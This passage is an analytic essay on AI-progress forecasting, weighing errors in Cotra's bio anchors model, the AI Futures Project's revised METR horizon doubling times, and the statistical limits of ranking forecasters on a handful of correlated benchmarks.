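*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the computation AGI requires was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. She may have, but her formula limits how far such an error moves the forecast date. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 21.6 years to close at her original growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. At her original rate, the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to shift the date by the same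 ten years, and nobody can check whether it is until someone builds AGI.

A different objection, from a commenter at Astral Codex Ten, is that Cotra gave about five reasons when she later shortened her timelines, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress. Evidently, the same model could produce an earlier date in other reasonable ways. Correcting the one input that later data proved wrong therefore explains the measured pace error well, but it does not show that the rest of the model was right.

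In early 2026 the AI Futures Project also corrected a growth rate. Its forecasters had assumed that METR's horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. On a simple exponential path from 1.5 hours to one working year of 2,000 hours, his faster doubling brings the date forward by almost 16 months, and his lower requirement brings it forward by about 6. The forecasters chose the faster rate partly because of METR's new task suite, so part of this correction reflects a change in measurement rather than in AI.

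### Whether a few benchmarks can rank forecasters

It is tempting to use results like these to decide whose forecasts to trust. A serious objection is that a handful of benchmarks supplies too little independent evidence, because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding by Ruan and co-authors that a single component explains around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. If five benchmarks behave that way and the other four components share the rest equally, the effective number of independent benchmarks is

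1 / (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.5.

This probably overstates the problem, because the finding is about differences between models, not errors in forecasts. The survey's median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench in the same year, so the errors were not all in the same direction.

But respondents' answers were correlated too, mostly positively. Someone who was optimistic about progress on one benchmark tended to be optimistic about the others, so a single year's progress can raise or lower a forecaster's scores on many questions at once. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. The first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second averaged +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance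 (p = 0.39).

The rankings also depend on when people answered. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Cotra came third although she answered a week before the announcement, overestimated most of the benchmarks and predicted little more than half of the actual revenue.

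Prediction intervals have the same weakness. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome:

| Question | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% of 146 |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% of 149 |
| OSWorld | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% of 132 |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% of 111 |
| Cybench | 70.0% of 130 |
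| Revenue | 57.7% of 111 |

Of all 906 intervals, 77% contained the actual outcome, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters. But the intervals covered only seven outcomes, so one result affects many of them at once. If revenue had grown threefold instead of almost fivefold, many of the intervals that missed would have been right with no change in the forecasts.

Metaculus hosted some of the same questions and at one point showed forecasts from only three or four people. This small group forecast 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified and $19.7 billion for revenue, both closer to the outcome than the large survey's medians. Its Cybench forecast was about as accurate as the survey's, and its OSWorld forecast, 52.3%, was further off. These results don't show that so small a group forecasts AI better than the survey's 421 respondents.

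Ranking forecasters reliably takes many questions. Suppose the better of two forecasters has a 60% chance of being closer to the outcome on any question. Over five independent questions, that forecaster would be closer on the majority only 68% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 65 independent questions. The survey had 11, so even if they were all independent, it would take about six years of such surveys to rank the two reliably.
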